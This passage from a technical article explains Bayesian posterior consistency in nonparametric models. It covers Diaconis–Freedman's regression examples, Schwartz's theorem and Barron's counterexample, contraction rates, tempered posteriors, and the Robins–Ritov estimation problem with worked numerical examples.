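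Barron identifies a serious defect in the prior, but it doesn't always produce a wrong estimate. The factor 1/n! is the same for every θ in the continuous part of the posterior, so rescaling removes it there. The same factor appears with a normal base, yet the estimate still converges to the true centre. The discreteness prevents the model from learning the shape of the errors, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the base is suitable.

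Diaconis and Freedman had no finite-sample theorem, but they expected the oscillation to appear in large finite samples when there are many parameters. They recommend a "what if" method, in which a statistician generates imaginary data before using a prior, computes the posterior and asks whether it would be acceptable. Their derivative of the posterior with respect to the prior helps find informative data sets to try. Data from the three-peaked density would expose the problem with Dalal's prior immediately, but only if the statistician thought to test errors with more than one peak. They conclude by advising against "the mechanical use of Bayesian nonparametric techniques".

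### Regression on infinitely many covariates

The choice of prior can also decide whether a regression model with ever more parameters learns anything. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (1998), Diaconis and Freedman consider subjects who each have an infinite sequence of yes-or-no characteristics, called covariates. A subject's response is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is an unknown function f of the covariates.

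The prior combines a sequence of theories. Under theory 0, all subjects have the same mean. Under theory k, only the first k covariates can matter, so the subjects fall into 2^k groups, each with its own mean. Theory k has weight w_k, and the weights have a finite sum. At stage n of the study there are 2^n subjects, one for each pattern of the first n covariates, and coin tosses determine their remaining covariates. At stage 10, for example, there are 1,024 subjects, and theory 10 gives each a separate mean.

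Diaconis and Freedman prove that if the group means within each theory have independent standard normal priors, the posterior is consistent for every f with a finite mean square. The weights can shrink at any speed, provided infinitely many are positive. If f depends only on the first k covariates and w_k is positive, the posterior probability that no later covariate matters also tends to one. They found this a little surprising, since many model selection methods choose models that are too complex.

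If each group mean instead has a flat prior, with density 1 along the whole line, the posterior is inconsistent for every f unless the theory weights fall extremely fast. Flat priors are a common way to express ignorance, but they are improper (their total weight is infinite). For consistency, the combined weight of theory n and all later theories must shrink faster than e^(−1.419 × 2^n), where 1.419 is ½ ln(2πe). For n = 10, this bound is about 10^−631. Weights proportional to 1/k! fall quickly, but their total from theory 10 onwards is 3 × 10^−7, far above the bound.

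The case where every true mean is zero, so that theory 0 is right, shows why. Under theory 10 with flat priors, the likelihood of each response is the area under a normal curve, which is 1 whatever the response. Theory 0 fits all the responses with a single mean, and its log-likelihood falls by about 1.419 per subject. After 1,024 subjects, the likelihood under theory 10 is more than 10^630 times that under theory 0, although theory 10 makes no predictions. Theory 10 estimates each subject's mean as that subject's own response, and more data cannot average out the noise because every new subject adds a new parameter.

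The size of this advantage depends on the density chosen for the improper prior, which is arbitrary because the prior can't be normalized. The likelihood of theory k includes that density as a factor 2^k times. Setting the density at 2 instead of 1 would multiply the likelihood of theory 10 by 2^1,024, but that of theory 0 only by 2.

With standard normal priors, theory 10 predicts that each response is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2, when the true variance is 1. This lowers its log-likelihood by about 0.097 per subject, and after 1,024 subjects the data typically favor theory 0 by a factor of more than 10^41. Diaconis and Freedman's general explanation for this success is that averaging normal distributions of variance 1 over different means never produces another normal distribution of variance 1, so a theory with one parameter per subject cannot reproduce the true distribution.

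They had arrived at this explanation after a puzzling result for yes-or-no responses, where f is the probability of a yes and each group's probability has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The posterior is consistent for every f except possibly the simplest, in which every subject's probability is one half. A single toss of a coin with uniformly distributed bias has the same probabilities as a toss of a fair coin, so a theory with one parameter per subject predicts the responses exactly as well as the truth does. Theory 0 predicts them slightly less well because its common probability must be estimated from the data.

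The theory weights then determine the outcome. The table compares theory 0 with theory n and all later theories combined when exactly half the responses are yes.

| Subjects | Likelihood advantage of the complex theories | Odds with weights 1/(k + 1)² | Odds with weights 1/2^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 26 | 2.4 to 1 for the complex theories | 20 to 1 for theory 0 |
| 1,048,576 | 817 | 40 to 1 for the complex theories | 640 to 1 for theory 0 |
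| 1,073,741,824 | 26,000 | 860 to 1 for the complex theories | 20,500 to 1 for theory 0 |

Both sets of weights favour simple theories, and few people would have a strong reason to prefer either. But the posterior converges to the truth only with the weights that halve at each step.

Diaconis and Freedman's explanation implies that recording two tosses per subject should remove the problem, although they do not prove it. If the bias is uniformly distributed, zero, one and two heads each have probability 1/3, whereas for a fair coin the probabilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The complex theories then lose about 0.059 in log-likelihood per subject.

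In the inconsistent case with one toss, theory n gives an estimate of two thirds for each subject who answered yes and one third for each who answered no, although the true probability is one half for every subject. These estimates average about one half over any large group defined by the first few covariates, so the posterior is accurate for group averages but not for individual subjects. The density that alternates between 2 and 0 on narrow strips is wrong in a similar way.

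## Conditions that guarantee convergence, and Barron's counterexample

Schwartz's theorem of 1965 gives two conditions that together make the posterior weight of a set of wrong hypotheses converge to zero. The prior must give enough weight to densities near the truth, and statistical tests must be able to distinguish the truth from the wrong hypotheses.

Suppose the observations X₁, …, X_n are independent draws from a density f₀. For any density f, let R_n(f) be the product of the ratios f(X_i)/f₀(X_i), which is the likelihood of f relative to the truth. If Π is the prior, the posterior weight of a set A of densities is

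posterior(A) = ∫_A R_n(f) dΠ(f) ÷ ∫ R_n(f) dΠ(f)

The integral in the numerator runs over A, and the one in the denominator runs over all densities in the model. We can call each integral the evidence for the set it covers. The likelihood of f₀ cancels, so computing the posterior doesn't require knowing f₀.

### Schwartz's theorem in outline

KL support keeps the denominator from shrinking exponentially. Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999) prove in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems* that, for any τ > 0, the total evidence eventually stays above e^(−τn). If a density's KL divergence from f₀ is below τ/2, then by the law of large numbers its likelihood ratio R_n(f) shrinks more slowly than e^(−τn), so R_n(f) × e^(τn) grows without limit. KL support gives these densities positive prior probability, so their combined evidence, multiplied by e^(τn), also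 grows without limit.

A lemma in *Semiparametric inference using fractional posteriors* (2023) gives a finite-sample version. It concerns the densities whose log-likelihood loss per observation has a mean and a mean square of at most ε². For n observations, the total evidence is at least the prior probability of these densities times e^(−2nε²), with probability at least 1 − 1/(nε²). For 10,000 observations and ε = 0.1, the factor is e^(−200), and the bound fails in at most 1% of samples.

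The numerator is harder to control. R_n(f) shrinks exponentially fast for each wrong density f, but A may contain infinitely many of them, and some may fit a particular sample by chance. When the data come from f₀, the expected value of R_n(f) is 1, however bad f is (or less than 1, if f gives some probability to values that f₀ rules out). The expected value of the numerator can therefore stay as large as the prior probability of A, even if the numerator is far smaller in most samples.

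Schwartz's second condition uses tests, which are rules for accepting or rejecting f₀ from the data. The probability of error must be at most e^(−cn), both for rejecting f₀ when it is true and for accepting f₀ when any density in A is true. If we count the evidence for A only in samples where the test accepts f₀, its average under f₀ is at most the average, over A, of the probability that the test wrongly accepts f₀. This is at most e^(−cn), so in such samples the evidence for A eventually stays below e^(−cn/2). Since the test rejects f₀ only finitely often and the denominator eventually stays above e^(−cn/4), the posterior weight of A eventually stays below e^(−cn/4).

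*Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* restates the testing condition in terms of mixtures. The restated condition requires that, for some fixed number of observations, no mixture of the densities in A gives almost the same joint distribution as f₀. Lucien Le Cam proved that the two forms are equivalent.

KL support is not necessary for consistency. *Criteria for posterior consistency* (2013) considers data that are uniform between 0 and θ, where θ is at most 1. If the truth is θ = 1, every smaller θ has an infinite KL divergence from it, so KL support requires positive prior probability at exactly 1. A uniform prior on θ does not meet this requirement, but its posterior concentrates just above the largest observation, which approaches 1 as the sample grows.

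### Why KL support gives only weak consistency

Tests for weak neighbourhoods always exist. A weak neighbourhood of f₀ is defined by the averages of finitely many bounded functions, and any distribution outside it differs from f₀ in at least one of these averages by at least a fixed amount ε. The test compares each average under f₀ with the sample average and rejects f₀ if any difference exceeds ε/2. For a function with values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a sampling error that large in a given direction by e^(−nε²/2), which is e^(−50) for 10,000 observations and ε = 0.1. KL support is therefore the only condition needed for weak consistency.

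The same approach fails for Hellinger neighbourhoods. Suppose we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into two million equal strips, choose half of them at random, and let the density be 2 on the chosen strips and 0 elsewhere. Each such density is far from uniform in Hellinger distance. But if we don't know which strips were chosen, a hundred draws from one of these densities look almost the same as a hundred draws from the uniform density. The only difference is that two draws land in the same strip in about 0.5% of samples from such a density, compared with about 0.25% of samples from the uniform density. This difference vanishes as the strips get narrower, so no test can separate the uniform density from all of these densities at once.

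### Barron's counterexample

Andrew Barron used such densities in 1988 to show that KL support alone does not guarantee Hellinger consistency. The 1999 paper contains the published version.

The true density is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Half the prior probability goes to strip densities, which are grouped into levels. Level N divides the interval into 2N² equal strips, and each density at that level equals 2 on N² of them and 0 on the rest. Level 1 has 2 such densities, level 2 has 70, and level 3 has 48,620. The densities at level N equally share a total weight proportional to 1/N². Every strip density is at Hellinger distance 0.77 from the true density.

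The other half of the prior goes to a smooth family,

f_θ(x) = exp(−θ + √(2θ) z(x))

where θ lies between 0 and 1, and z(x) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability x. The uniform density is θ = 0, and the KL divergence of f_θ from it is simply θ. The prior density of θ is proportional to e^(−1/θ). Every interval next to zero has positive probability, so the truth is in the KL support. But these probabilities are extremely small. Within the smooth half, θ is below 0.1 with probability 2.6 in a million and below 0.01 with probability about 2 × 10^−47.

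Each observation has a 50% chance of ruling out any particular strip density. The density survives n observations with probability 2^(−n), and its likelihood is then 2^n times that of the truth. Any single strip density is soon ruled out, but the high levels contain so many that some always survive.

If N is at least n, the share of level-N densities that are still possible after n observations is at least 2^(−n) × (1 − (n − 1)/N²)^n. Multiplying by 2^n gives the evidence per unit of prior weight, which is at least about 0.37 for large n. The levels from n upwards together have a prior weight of about 0.3/n. The evidence for the strip densities therefore falls only about as fast as 1/n, and Barron and colleagues' bound works out at 0.041/n.

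For the smooth family, the prior contributes a factor e^(−1/θ), and the likelihood contributes e^(−nθ + √(2θ)S), where S is the sum of z(X_i). Values of θ near zero have little prior weight, and larger values fit the data poorly. The combined penalty 1/θ + nθ is smallest at θ = 1/√n, where it equals 2√n. So whenever S is zero or negative, the evidence for the smooth family is at most 3.4 × e^(−2√n). Under the true distribution, S is a sum of independent standard normal variables, so it is negative for infinitely many n.

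After 100 observations, the evidence for the strip densities is at least 0.0004. If S is zero or negative, the evidence for the smooth family is at most 7 × 10^−9. The odds are then at least 59,000 to 1 in favour of the strip densities, which are all far from the truth, and after 10,000 observations they are at least 10^80 to 1.

Barron and colleagues conclude that the posterior weight of the strip densities comes arbitrarily close to one infinitely often. A similar bound gives the stronger result that this weight tends to one. When S is positive, the evidence for the smooth family is at most 3.4 × e^(−√(2n) + S²/n). By the law of the iterated logarithm, S²/n eventually stays below 3 ln ln n, so the evidence then remains far below 0.041/n. With 100 observations, the strip densities already get at least three quarters of the posterior weight in about 98% of samples.

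This posterior nevertheless predicts well. After 100 observations in separate strips, the average of the surviving densities at level 100 is 2 on those strips, which cover 0.5% of the interval, and 0.995 everywhere else. This average is almost uniform, although each density in it is 0 on half the interval. It therefore predicts the next observation almost as well as the true density does, but a single density drawn from the posterior is a very poor estimate of the truth.

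### Ruling out the rough densities

The prior in Barron's example gives too much weight to rough densities. Suppose the weight of level N fell like e^(−N²) instead of 1/N². After n observations, the data typically occupy more than half the strips at every level with N² below about 0.7n, which rules out all densities at those levels. The remaining levels would have prior weight of at most about e^(−0.7n), far too little to outweigh the smooth family at around e^(−2√n), so the posterior would converge to the truth.

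The consistency theorem of Barron and colleagues generalises this idea. Besides KL support, it requires a set of densities for each sample size n, called a sieve, that a limited number of upper bounds can cover. The number of bounds may grow exponentially with n, but only at a small rate, and the prior weight outside the sieve must fall exponentially. Barron's prior fails this condition because a sieve of the permitted size includes levels only up to some multiple of √n, and the higher levels still have prior weight of order 1/√n.

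Some familiar priors meet the condition. A Pólya tree is a tail-free prior, like those of Fabius, that repeatedly divides the interval in half and splits the probability randomly between the halves. It meets the condition if the left half's share at level k has a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 8^k, and the truth has a finite KL divergence from the centre of the prior. The splits then quickly become almost even. At the third level, the left half's share has a standard deviation of only 0.016. This prevents the densities from oscillating strongly at fine scales.

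Stephen Walker found a condition that does not use a sieve. It requires KL support and a way to divide the model into countably many pieces, of any chosen diameter or smaller, so that the square roots of their prior probabilities have a finite sum. Square roots help because the expected square root of a wrong density's likelihood ratio falls exponentially, even though the expected ratio itself can stay at 1. Walker also uses martingales to derive sieve-free conditions in *New approaches to Bayesian consistency* (2005).

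### How fast the posterior contracts

Consistency doesn't determine how much data the posterior needs to get close to the truth. Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart answered this question in *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions* (2000) with a theorem about a radius ε_n that shrinks while nε_n² tends to infinity. The theorem requires a constant C and a set P_n, containing most of the prior mass, that satisfy three conditions. The last column of the table uses n = 10,000, ε_n = 0.1 and C = 1.

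| Condition | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mass | Densities near the truth have prior probability of at least e^(−Cnε_n²) | At least 4 × 10^−44 |
| Complexity | P_n contains at most e^(nε_n²) densities that are all ε_n or more apart | At most 3 × 10^43 |
| Leftover set | The prior probability outside P_n is at most e^(−(C + 4)nε_n²) | At most 7 × 10^−218 |

"Near" in the first row means that the log-likelihood loss per observation has a mean and a mean square of at most ε_n². "Apart" in the second row refers to Hellinger distance or total variation. Under these conditions, for a large enough constant M, the posterior probability of the set of densities at distance Mε_n or more from the truth tends to zero in probability.

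KL support requires only that the prior put positive probability near the truth. The prior-mass condition also requires that this probability not fall too quickly as the neighbourhood shrinks, which keeps the denominator of the posterior above roughly e^(−(C + 2)nε_n²).

The complexity condition ensures that the tests exist. A test against a single small ball of densities at distance Mε_n has an error probability of about e^(−KM²nε_n²), for some constant K. There are at most e^(nε_n²) balls to test against, so their total error is negligible when M is large enough.

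Densities outside P_n can be as numerous and rough as we like, because the leftover condition limits their total prior probability. On average, their evidence is at most that probability, which is smaller than the denominator. Ghosal and colleagues consider this condition less essential than the other two, because it holds automatically when P_n is the whole model.

If e^(nε_n²) balls cover the model, a prior that spreads its weight evenly gives each ball a probability of about e^(−nε_n²), so the two main conditions match. No uniform distribution exists on an infinite-dimensional model, but Ghosal and colleagues interpret their theorem to mean that the prior should be roughly uniform if the posterior is to attain the best possible rate.

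Barron's prior meets the prior-mass condition with ε_n of about n^(−1/4). The prior probability outside P_n must then fall at least as fast as e^(−4√n). But the complexity condition restricts P_n to levels up to about n^(1/4), so the probability outside it is of order n^(−1/4), which is too large.

For densities in d dimensions with α smooth derivatives, the complexity condition gives a radius of about n^(−α/(2α + d)). In one dimension with α = 2, shrinking the radius tenfold takes about 316 times as much data, compared with 100 times in a smooth model with finitely many parameters. Goyal and Póczos (2026), in *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning*, apply the same formula to natural images, using 19 as an optimistic estimate of the number of dimensions in which such images really vary. With α = 2, a tenfold reduction would then take more than 10^11 times as much data.

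Image generators improve much faster than this in practice, which Goyal and Póczos attribute to structure that smoothness assumptions don't capture. They use the framework of Ghosal and colleagues to show that under a prior with "sparse dimension" k, some estimator has an average error of about √(k/n), up to logarithmic factors. Their result assumes that the statistician knows the prior from which the distribution is drawn.

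### Tempered posteriors

The complexity conditions are needed because wrong densities can fit by chance, and the full likelihood rewards a lucky fit heavily. A tempered posterior reduces the reward by raising the likelihood to a power α, the learning rate, usually between 0 and 1:

tempered posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(θ)^α

For a coin with 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, a learning rate of one half has the same effect as observing 350 heads in 500 tosses. Under a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval widens from 0.671–0.728 to 0.658–0.739.

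Walker and Hjort (2001), in *On Bayesian consistency*, viewed this as an ordinary posterior whose prior depends on the data, being the original prior divided by a power of the likelihood. They proved that KL support is enough for Hellinger consistency when α = 1/2. Xing and Ranneby (2012), in *On strong Hellinger consistency of posterior distributions*, extended the theorem to every α between 0 and 1.

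The proof for α = 1/2 needs no tests. The expected value of √(f(X)/f₀(X)) under the truth is 1 − d²/2, where d is the Hellinger distance between f and f₀. For n observations, the expected square root of R_n(f) is therefore at most e^(−nd²/2). The average of this expectation over all densities farther than ε from f₀, however many there are, is at most e^(−nε²/2). KL support keeps the tempered denominator above this bound, by the same argument as before.

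In Barron's example, every surviving strip density has a likelihood ratio of exactly 2^n, so a learning rate of one half multiplies the evidence for the strip densities by 2^(−n/2). At n = 100 this factor is about 10^−15, so the tempered evidence for the strip densities averages at most 4 × 10^−16. If S is zero, the tempered evidence for the smooth family is about 2 × 10^−7, hundreds of millions of times greater.

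Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang (2016), in *Bayesian fractional posteriors*, obtained rates as well as consistency. For a learning rate below one, the contraction rate depends only on the prior mass near the truth, whereas their counterexample shows that the ordinary posterior also needs some control of complexity. Removing the need for that control allows a wider choice of priors, including heavy-tailed ones. *Bayesian sparse multiple regression for simultaneous rank reduction and variable selection* (2016) explains that the usual requirement of exponentially small prior weight outside a sieve essentially excludes such priors, and notes that the prior-mass condition can still be difficult to prove.

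Tempering makes the posterior less concentrated, as the coin interval shows. The guarantee also weakens as the learning rate α approaches one, because the expected value of R_n(f)^α shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 − α. In correctly specified models, this weakening changes the constant in the contraction rate but not the power of n. Choosing the learning rate for a misspecified model is a separate problem.

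The *Supplement of Repairing Bayesian Inconsistency* notes that tempering does not help when the prior lacks mass near the truth in KL divergence, and attributes Diaconis and Freedman's inconsistency results to this lack of mass. Bayesian inference fails in Freedman's 1963 example for the same reason.

### How contrived is the counterexample?

Bariletto and Walker describe Barron's construction as the only known violation of Hellinger consistency under KL support, and ask what such a violation requires. They show that Barron's prior gives a consistent posterior at every density in the model except the uniform density.

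Their general result covers models in which the posterior eventually puts no weight on densities whose likelihood ratio exceeds e^(βn), for some fixed β. Barron's model meets this condition with β = ln 2. If such a model is inconsistent under KL support, then with positive probability the posterior puts non-negligible weight, at infinitely many sample sizes, on densities that fit the data exponentially better than the true density. There must also be a rate γ such that, at infinitely many sample sizes, the densities with likelihood ratios near e^(γn) have prior probability near e^(−γn). If their prior probability were much smaller, their posterior weight would be negligible. It cannot be much larger, because the total evidence has an expected value of at most 1 and so almost never grows exponentially.

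Bariletto and Walker argue that no realistic prior can meet this requirement, because the likelihood ratio depends on the unknown truth. A statistician would have to know the truth and build the prior around it, probably with lumps of probability on carefully chosen densities. The numerical condition is a theorem, but their argument that only a contrived prior can satisfy it is informal.

A version of the yes-or-no regression from the previous section suggests that this claim is too strong. Suppose that fair coin tosses determine each subject's covariates and response, so that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. The theories and uniform priors are the same as before, with theory weights proportional to 1/(k + 1)². Theory 0 puts the truth in the KL support. After a million subjects, half of whom answered yes, the evidence for theory 0 is about 0.00076. Theories 45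 and above almost certainly put every subject in a separate group and so predict the responses as well as the truth does. Their combined evidence therefore equals their prior weight, 0.013. The odds in their favour are about 18 to 1 and grow without limit as more data arrive.

The densities under these complex theories are typically at Hellinger distance 0.34 from the truth, so the posterior is inconsistent. The likelihood ratio is at most 2 per observation, which puts the model within Bariletto and Walker's class, and their numerical condition holds with γ = ln 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19. But the prior has no lumps of probability on chosen densities, and it can be written down without knowing the truth. It fails because its average prediction, a probability of one half, happens to be exactly right. Bariletto and Walker suspect that this kind of match matters, since the strip densities in Barron's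 prior also average to exactly the uniform density. Such a match is rare among all possible truths, but less rare when the prior is symmetric and the truth is simple, such as "no effect".

Bariletto and Walker's result applies only to density estimation from independent, identically distributed data, with the truth in the KL support and the likelihood ratio bounded as described. They note that nonparametric mixtures, a widely used class of models, may exceed this bound. The result does not cover misspecified models or priors without KL support, such as the Dirichlet prior in the location problem. Kleijn has generalised Schwartz's KL condition to dependent data, but Bariletto and Walker's argument does not automatically extend to such data, because it uses KL support to bound the total evidence for independent observations.

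## Estimating one average in a model with a very large unknown part

The theorems in the previous section concern how close the posterior comes to a whole density, but researchers often need only one number, such as the share of a population with some disease. In 1997, James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published an example in which a simple weighted average estimates such a number accurately, but the posterior from a natural prior can concentrate around a wrong value. The version below follows Larry Wasserman's simplification in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012).

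A researcher draws n people at random and records each person's covariates X. The outcome Y, which is 0 or 1, is expensive to measure, so the researcher tosses a biased coin for each person and measures Y only if the result, R, is 1. The researcher chooses the probability of measurement, π(x), for each covariate value x, and so knows it exactly. This probability may vary with x in a complicated way but never falls below some fixed positive number. Among people with the same covariates, the coin toss is independent of the outcome.

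Let θ(x) be the probability that Y = 1 for people with covariates x. The goal is to estimate ψ, the average of θ(x) over the population. Although ψ is a single number, the unknown part of the model is the whole function θ. Robins and Wasserman suggest imagining 100,000 covariates and 1,000 people.

### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

The classical solution weights each measured outcome by one over its probability of measurement:

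ψ̂ = (1/n) × sum over all people of R_i × Y_i ÷ π(X_i)

If the coin selects a person who had a one in ten chance of being measured, that person counts ten times, to make up for the nine similar people it typically leaves out. For a person with covariates x, the term RY/π(x) has expected value π(x)θ(x)/π(x) = θ(x). Averaging over x gives ψ, so the estimator is unbiased for any θ.

The variance of one term is the average of θ(x)/π(x), minus ψ². If π is at least 0.1 everywhere, this variance is at most 10ψ − ψ², which never exceeds 9. With 10,000 people, the standard error is then at most 0.03. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a 95% confidence interval that is valid for every θ and every sample size. The interval is wide, at ±0.136 for these numbers.

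### Why the posterior does not depend on π

The likelihood of a function θ is the product over all people of

π(X_i)^(R_i) × (1 − π(X_i))^(1 − R_i) × θ(X_i)^(R_i Y_i) × (1 − θ(X_i))^(R_i (1 − Y_i))

The two factors that contain π are the same for every hypothesis about θ, so they cancel when we rescale. If the prior on θ does not depend on π either, the posterior depends only on the measured outcomes and the covariates of the people measured. Two researchers who used different coins but measured the same people and got the same results would report the same posterior.

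Suppose 20 yes-or-no covariates divide the population into 2^20 = 1,048,576 equally common cells. The sample has 10,000 people, and each cell's θ has an independent uniform prior. A cell with no measured outcome has a posterior mean of 1/2, and one measured yes raises a cell's mean to 2/3. Even if the researcher measured all 10,000 outcomes and every one was a yes, the posterior mean of ψ would be at most 0.5016. The 95% credible interval would extend only about 0.0006 on either side.

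The average of a million independent uniform numbers has a standard deviation of 0.0003, so this prior puts almost all its probability on values of ψ very close to 0.5 before any data are seen, even though uniform priors look noncommittal. *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (Ritov, 2025) makes the same point about any large set of parameters that a statistician treats as similar and unrelated. The prior then fixes the average of every large subset almost exactly, an assumption few people would knowingly make.

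Freedman's theorem for finitely many outcomes still applies, so this posterior converges eventually. But if the true ψ is 0.9 and π is 0.1 everywhere, it takes roughly 260 million people to bring the posterior mean within 0.03 of the truth. Each additional yes-or-no covariate doubles that number.

### A shared mean

The obvious fix is to let the cells share an unknown mean. Each θ(x) is then an independent draw from a common distribution whose mean is estimated from the data. Since hardly any cell contains two people, the posterior mean of ψ is close to the proportion of yeses among the measured outcomes. Ritov argues that a Bayesian whose prior expresses real beliefs should use approximately this estimate.

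It works when π and θ are unrelated. Suppose instead that θ and π are both 0.9 in half the cells and both 0.1 in the other half, so that ψ is 0.5. Among 10,000 people, the researcher measures about 4,500 from the first half, with 4,050 yeses, and 500 from the second, with 50 yeses. The proportion of yeses is 4,100/5,000 = 0.82, and the posterior concentrates there with a standard deviation of about 0.005. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is (4,050/0.9 + 50/0.1)/10,000 = 0.5, with a standard error of 0.009.

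Robins and Ritov proved that this weakness affects every method that leaves out π. An estimator that is not a function of π cannot be uniformly consistent, which means that no sample size guarantees an estimate close to ψ for all possible θ and π. *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (Ritov, Bickel and colleagues, 2012) gives a short proof with a single covariate between 0 and 1. The proof divides this interval into far more pieces than there are people. In each piece, π is 3/4 on one half and 1/4 on the other, in random order. The proof then compares two possible functions θ. In case A, θ is 5/8 everywhere. In case B, θ equals π, so its average is 1/2.

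With 3,200 people, the typical counts are as follows.

| | Case A (ψ = 0.625) | Case B (ψ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured where π is 3/4 | 1,200, of whom 750 yes | 1,200, of whom 900 yes |
| Measured where π is 1/4 | 400, of whom 250 yes | 400, of whom 100 yes |
| Total | 1,600, of whom 1,000 yes | 1,600, of whom 1,000 yes |
| Horvitz–Thompson estimate | 0.625 | 0.5 |

Someone who does not know π sees only the totals, which are the same in both cases. No two people fall in the same piece, so their positions add no information. A posterior that does not depend on π must therefore be wrong in at least one case, although anyone who knows π can tell the two cases apart.

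*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains that the same conclusion applies to maximum likelihood and to any other method that follows the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence in the data is in the likelihood function. According to *Frasian Inference* (2012), a Bayesian region with correct coverage also shrinks more slowly than the Horvitz–Thompson interval, at a logarithmic rate at best rather than in proportion to 1/√n. Going from a thousand people to a million would narrow an interval proportional to 1/√n by a factor of 32, and one proportional to 1/ln n by a factor of 2.

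These results are consistent with Doob's theorem. Ritov and colleagues prove a stronger version of it, which says that if some estimator is accurate to order 1/√n uniformly over the model, the posterior is equally accurate on a set of parameters with prior probability one. Someone whose prior treats the cells as independent draws, unrelated to π, gives probability zero to the two halves in the example above.

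### Priors that depend on π

The economist Christopher Sims offered several Bayesian replies. One, as Robins and Wasserman describe it, is to replace each person's data with the single number Z = RY/π(X) and model Z directly. The posterior for ψ then closely follows the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Robins and Wasserman accept that this works but find it odd for a Bayesian to discard the original data. They also note that π affects the answer only because Z is computed from it.

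Sims also pointed out that the data provide so little information about θ because the prior treats neighbouring values of θ as unrelated. A prior that favours smooth functions would let each person's outcome inform the estimates for similar people. Robins and Wasserman answer that with many covariates this requires extreme smoothness, which introduces a large bias. In the 20-covariate example, a cell and the 20 cells that differ from it in one covariate together contain 0.2 sampled people on average, so the prior would have to treat people who differ in two or more covariates as nearly the same.

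A related approach, which Robins and Wasserman say Sims did not mention explicitly, is to choose a prior for θ that depends on π. Harmeling and Toussaint (2007), in *Bayesian Estimators for Robins-Ritov's Problem*, derived estimators very similar to Horvitz–Thompson by extending the model of how the data arise. Ritov and colleagues build on their suggestion. They give each cell a prior mean p(x) whose log-odds are τ/π(x), where τ is one unknown number for the whole population. The likelihood of τ is highest where

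sum over measured people of (Y_i − p(X_i)) ÷ π(X_i) = 0

By this equation, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate equals the same weighted sum with p(X_i) in place of Y_i. In a large sample, that sum is close to the average of p(x) over all cells, which is also approximately the posterior mean of ψ. So the posterior mean differs from the Horvitz–Thompson estimate by at most order 1/√n.

In the example with two halves, the equation holds at τ = 0, so every cell gets a prior mean of 0.5. The estimate of ψ is correct, but the posterior also puts the average of the well-measured half at about 0.5, although 4,050 of the 4,500 outcomes measured there were yeses. Ritov and colleagues warn that the prior gives inconsistent estimates of other quantities, such as the average among people with π above some level. Adding a constant to the log-odds would fix the two-halves example, but a subgroup defined by another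 covariate would then need its own term.

Longhai Li proposed a similar hierarchical estimator in 2010. Ritov and colleagues consider it inconsistent in general, because it converges to ψ only if the measured people have the same average outcome as the whole population. In the two-halves example these averages are 0.82 and 0.5. Ghosh proposed binning the data and smoothing the results. One way to bin is to group people with similar values of π. Everyone in a group then has nearly the same chance of being measured, so the proportion of yeses among the measured people estimates the group's average. Weighting the groups by size gives ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, and this time the estimates for both halves are right as well. A Bayesian version would give every group its own unknown mean, which again makes the prior depend on π.

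Robins and Wasserman agree that a prior "chosen just right" can reproduce a good frequentist estimate. They call this "frequentist pursuit" and ask why anyone should bother, since the frequentist estimate is available directly. They also argue that a prior expressing real beliefs has to be independent of π. The person who chose π may have known something about θ, but the statistician can ask for that person's opinion on θ and then has no reason to change the prior again on learning π. Ritov and colleagues give the example of a university that selects students for a survey using everything in its records, when the statistician only wants to know how many of them are firstborn.

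This argument treats independence as the neutral choice, which Linero (2021) disputes in *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior*. Ignorability is the condition under which inference about the outcomes doesn't require a model of which outcomes are missing. Linero shows that in many high-dimensional problems, ignorability implies a prior tightly concentrated around zero for the selection bias, meaning the difference between the average outcome of the measured people and that of the whole population.

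Suppose the million cells are independent draws from any common distribution, and π is 0.9 in half of them and 0.1 in the other half. The prior standard deviation of the selection bias is then at most 0.0004. The actual bias in the example is 0.32, about 800 standard deviations from zero. Few researchers would bet, at the odds this prior implies, that the people they measured are representative to within a tenth of a percentage point. Researchers who would refuse that bet do not hold the independent prior, and a prior that depends on π describes their beliefs more accurately.

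Linero shows how to build high-dimensional models whose priors express sensible beliefs about selection bias, and describes narrow circumstances in which ignorability is less of a problem. His argument answers the charge that a dependent prior merely copies the frequentist method. But the statistician still has to notice that the selection bias matters and then give it its own prior, which is difficult in practice.

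### Weighting the likelihood itself

Another response is to replace the ordinary likelihood. In *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World*, Thomas, Denault and colleagues (2026) raise each observation's likelihood to a power, or weight, equal to the observation's density in the target population divided by its density in the population that produced the data. A tempered posterior, by contrast, uses the same power for all observations. The paper shows that the weighted posterior converges to the parameter that minimises the KL divergence from the target population. The statistician computes the weights first and holds them fixed, so the model for the outcomes cannot influence them.

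Their theorems cover models with finitely many parameters. In the Robins–Ritov example, we can use a model whose only parameter is ψ and weight each measured person by 1/π(X_i). With a uniform prior, the weighted posterior density is proportional to ψ^A (1 − ψ)^B, where A and B are the total weights of the yes and no answers. In the two-halves example, both totals are 5,000, so the posterior is centred on the correct value, 0.5.

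However, the posterior is too narrow. Its standard deviation is 0.005, as if the researcher had measured all 10,000 people, but its centre varies across repeated samples with a standard deviation of 0.012. A 95% credible interval would therefore contain the true value only about 59% of the time. Thomas and colleagues prove that this mismatch is general and recommend rescaling the intervals with a variance estimated from the data.

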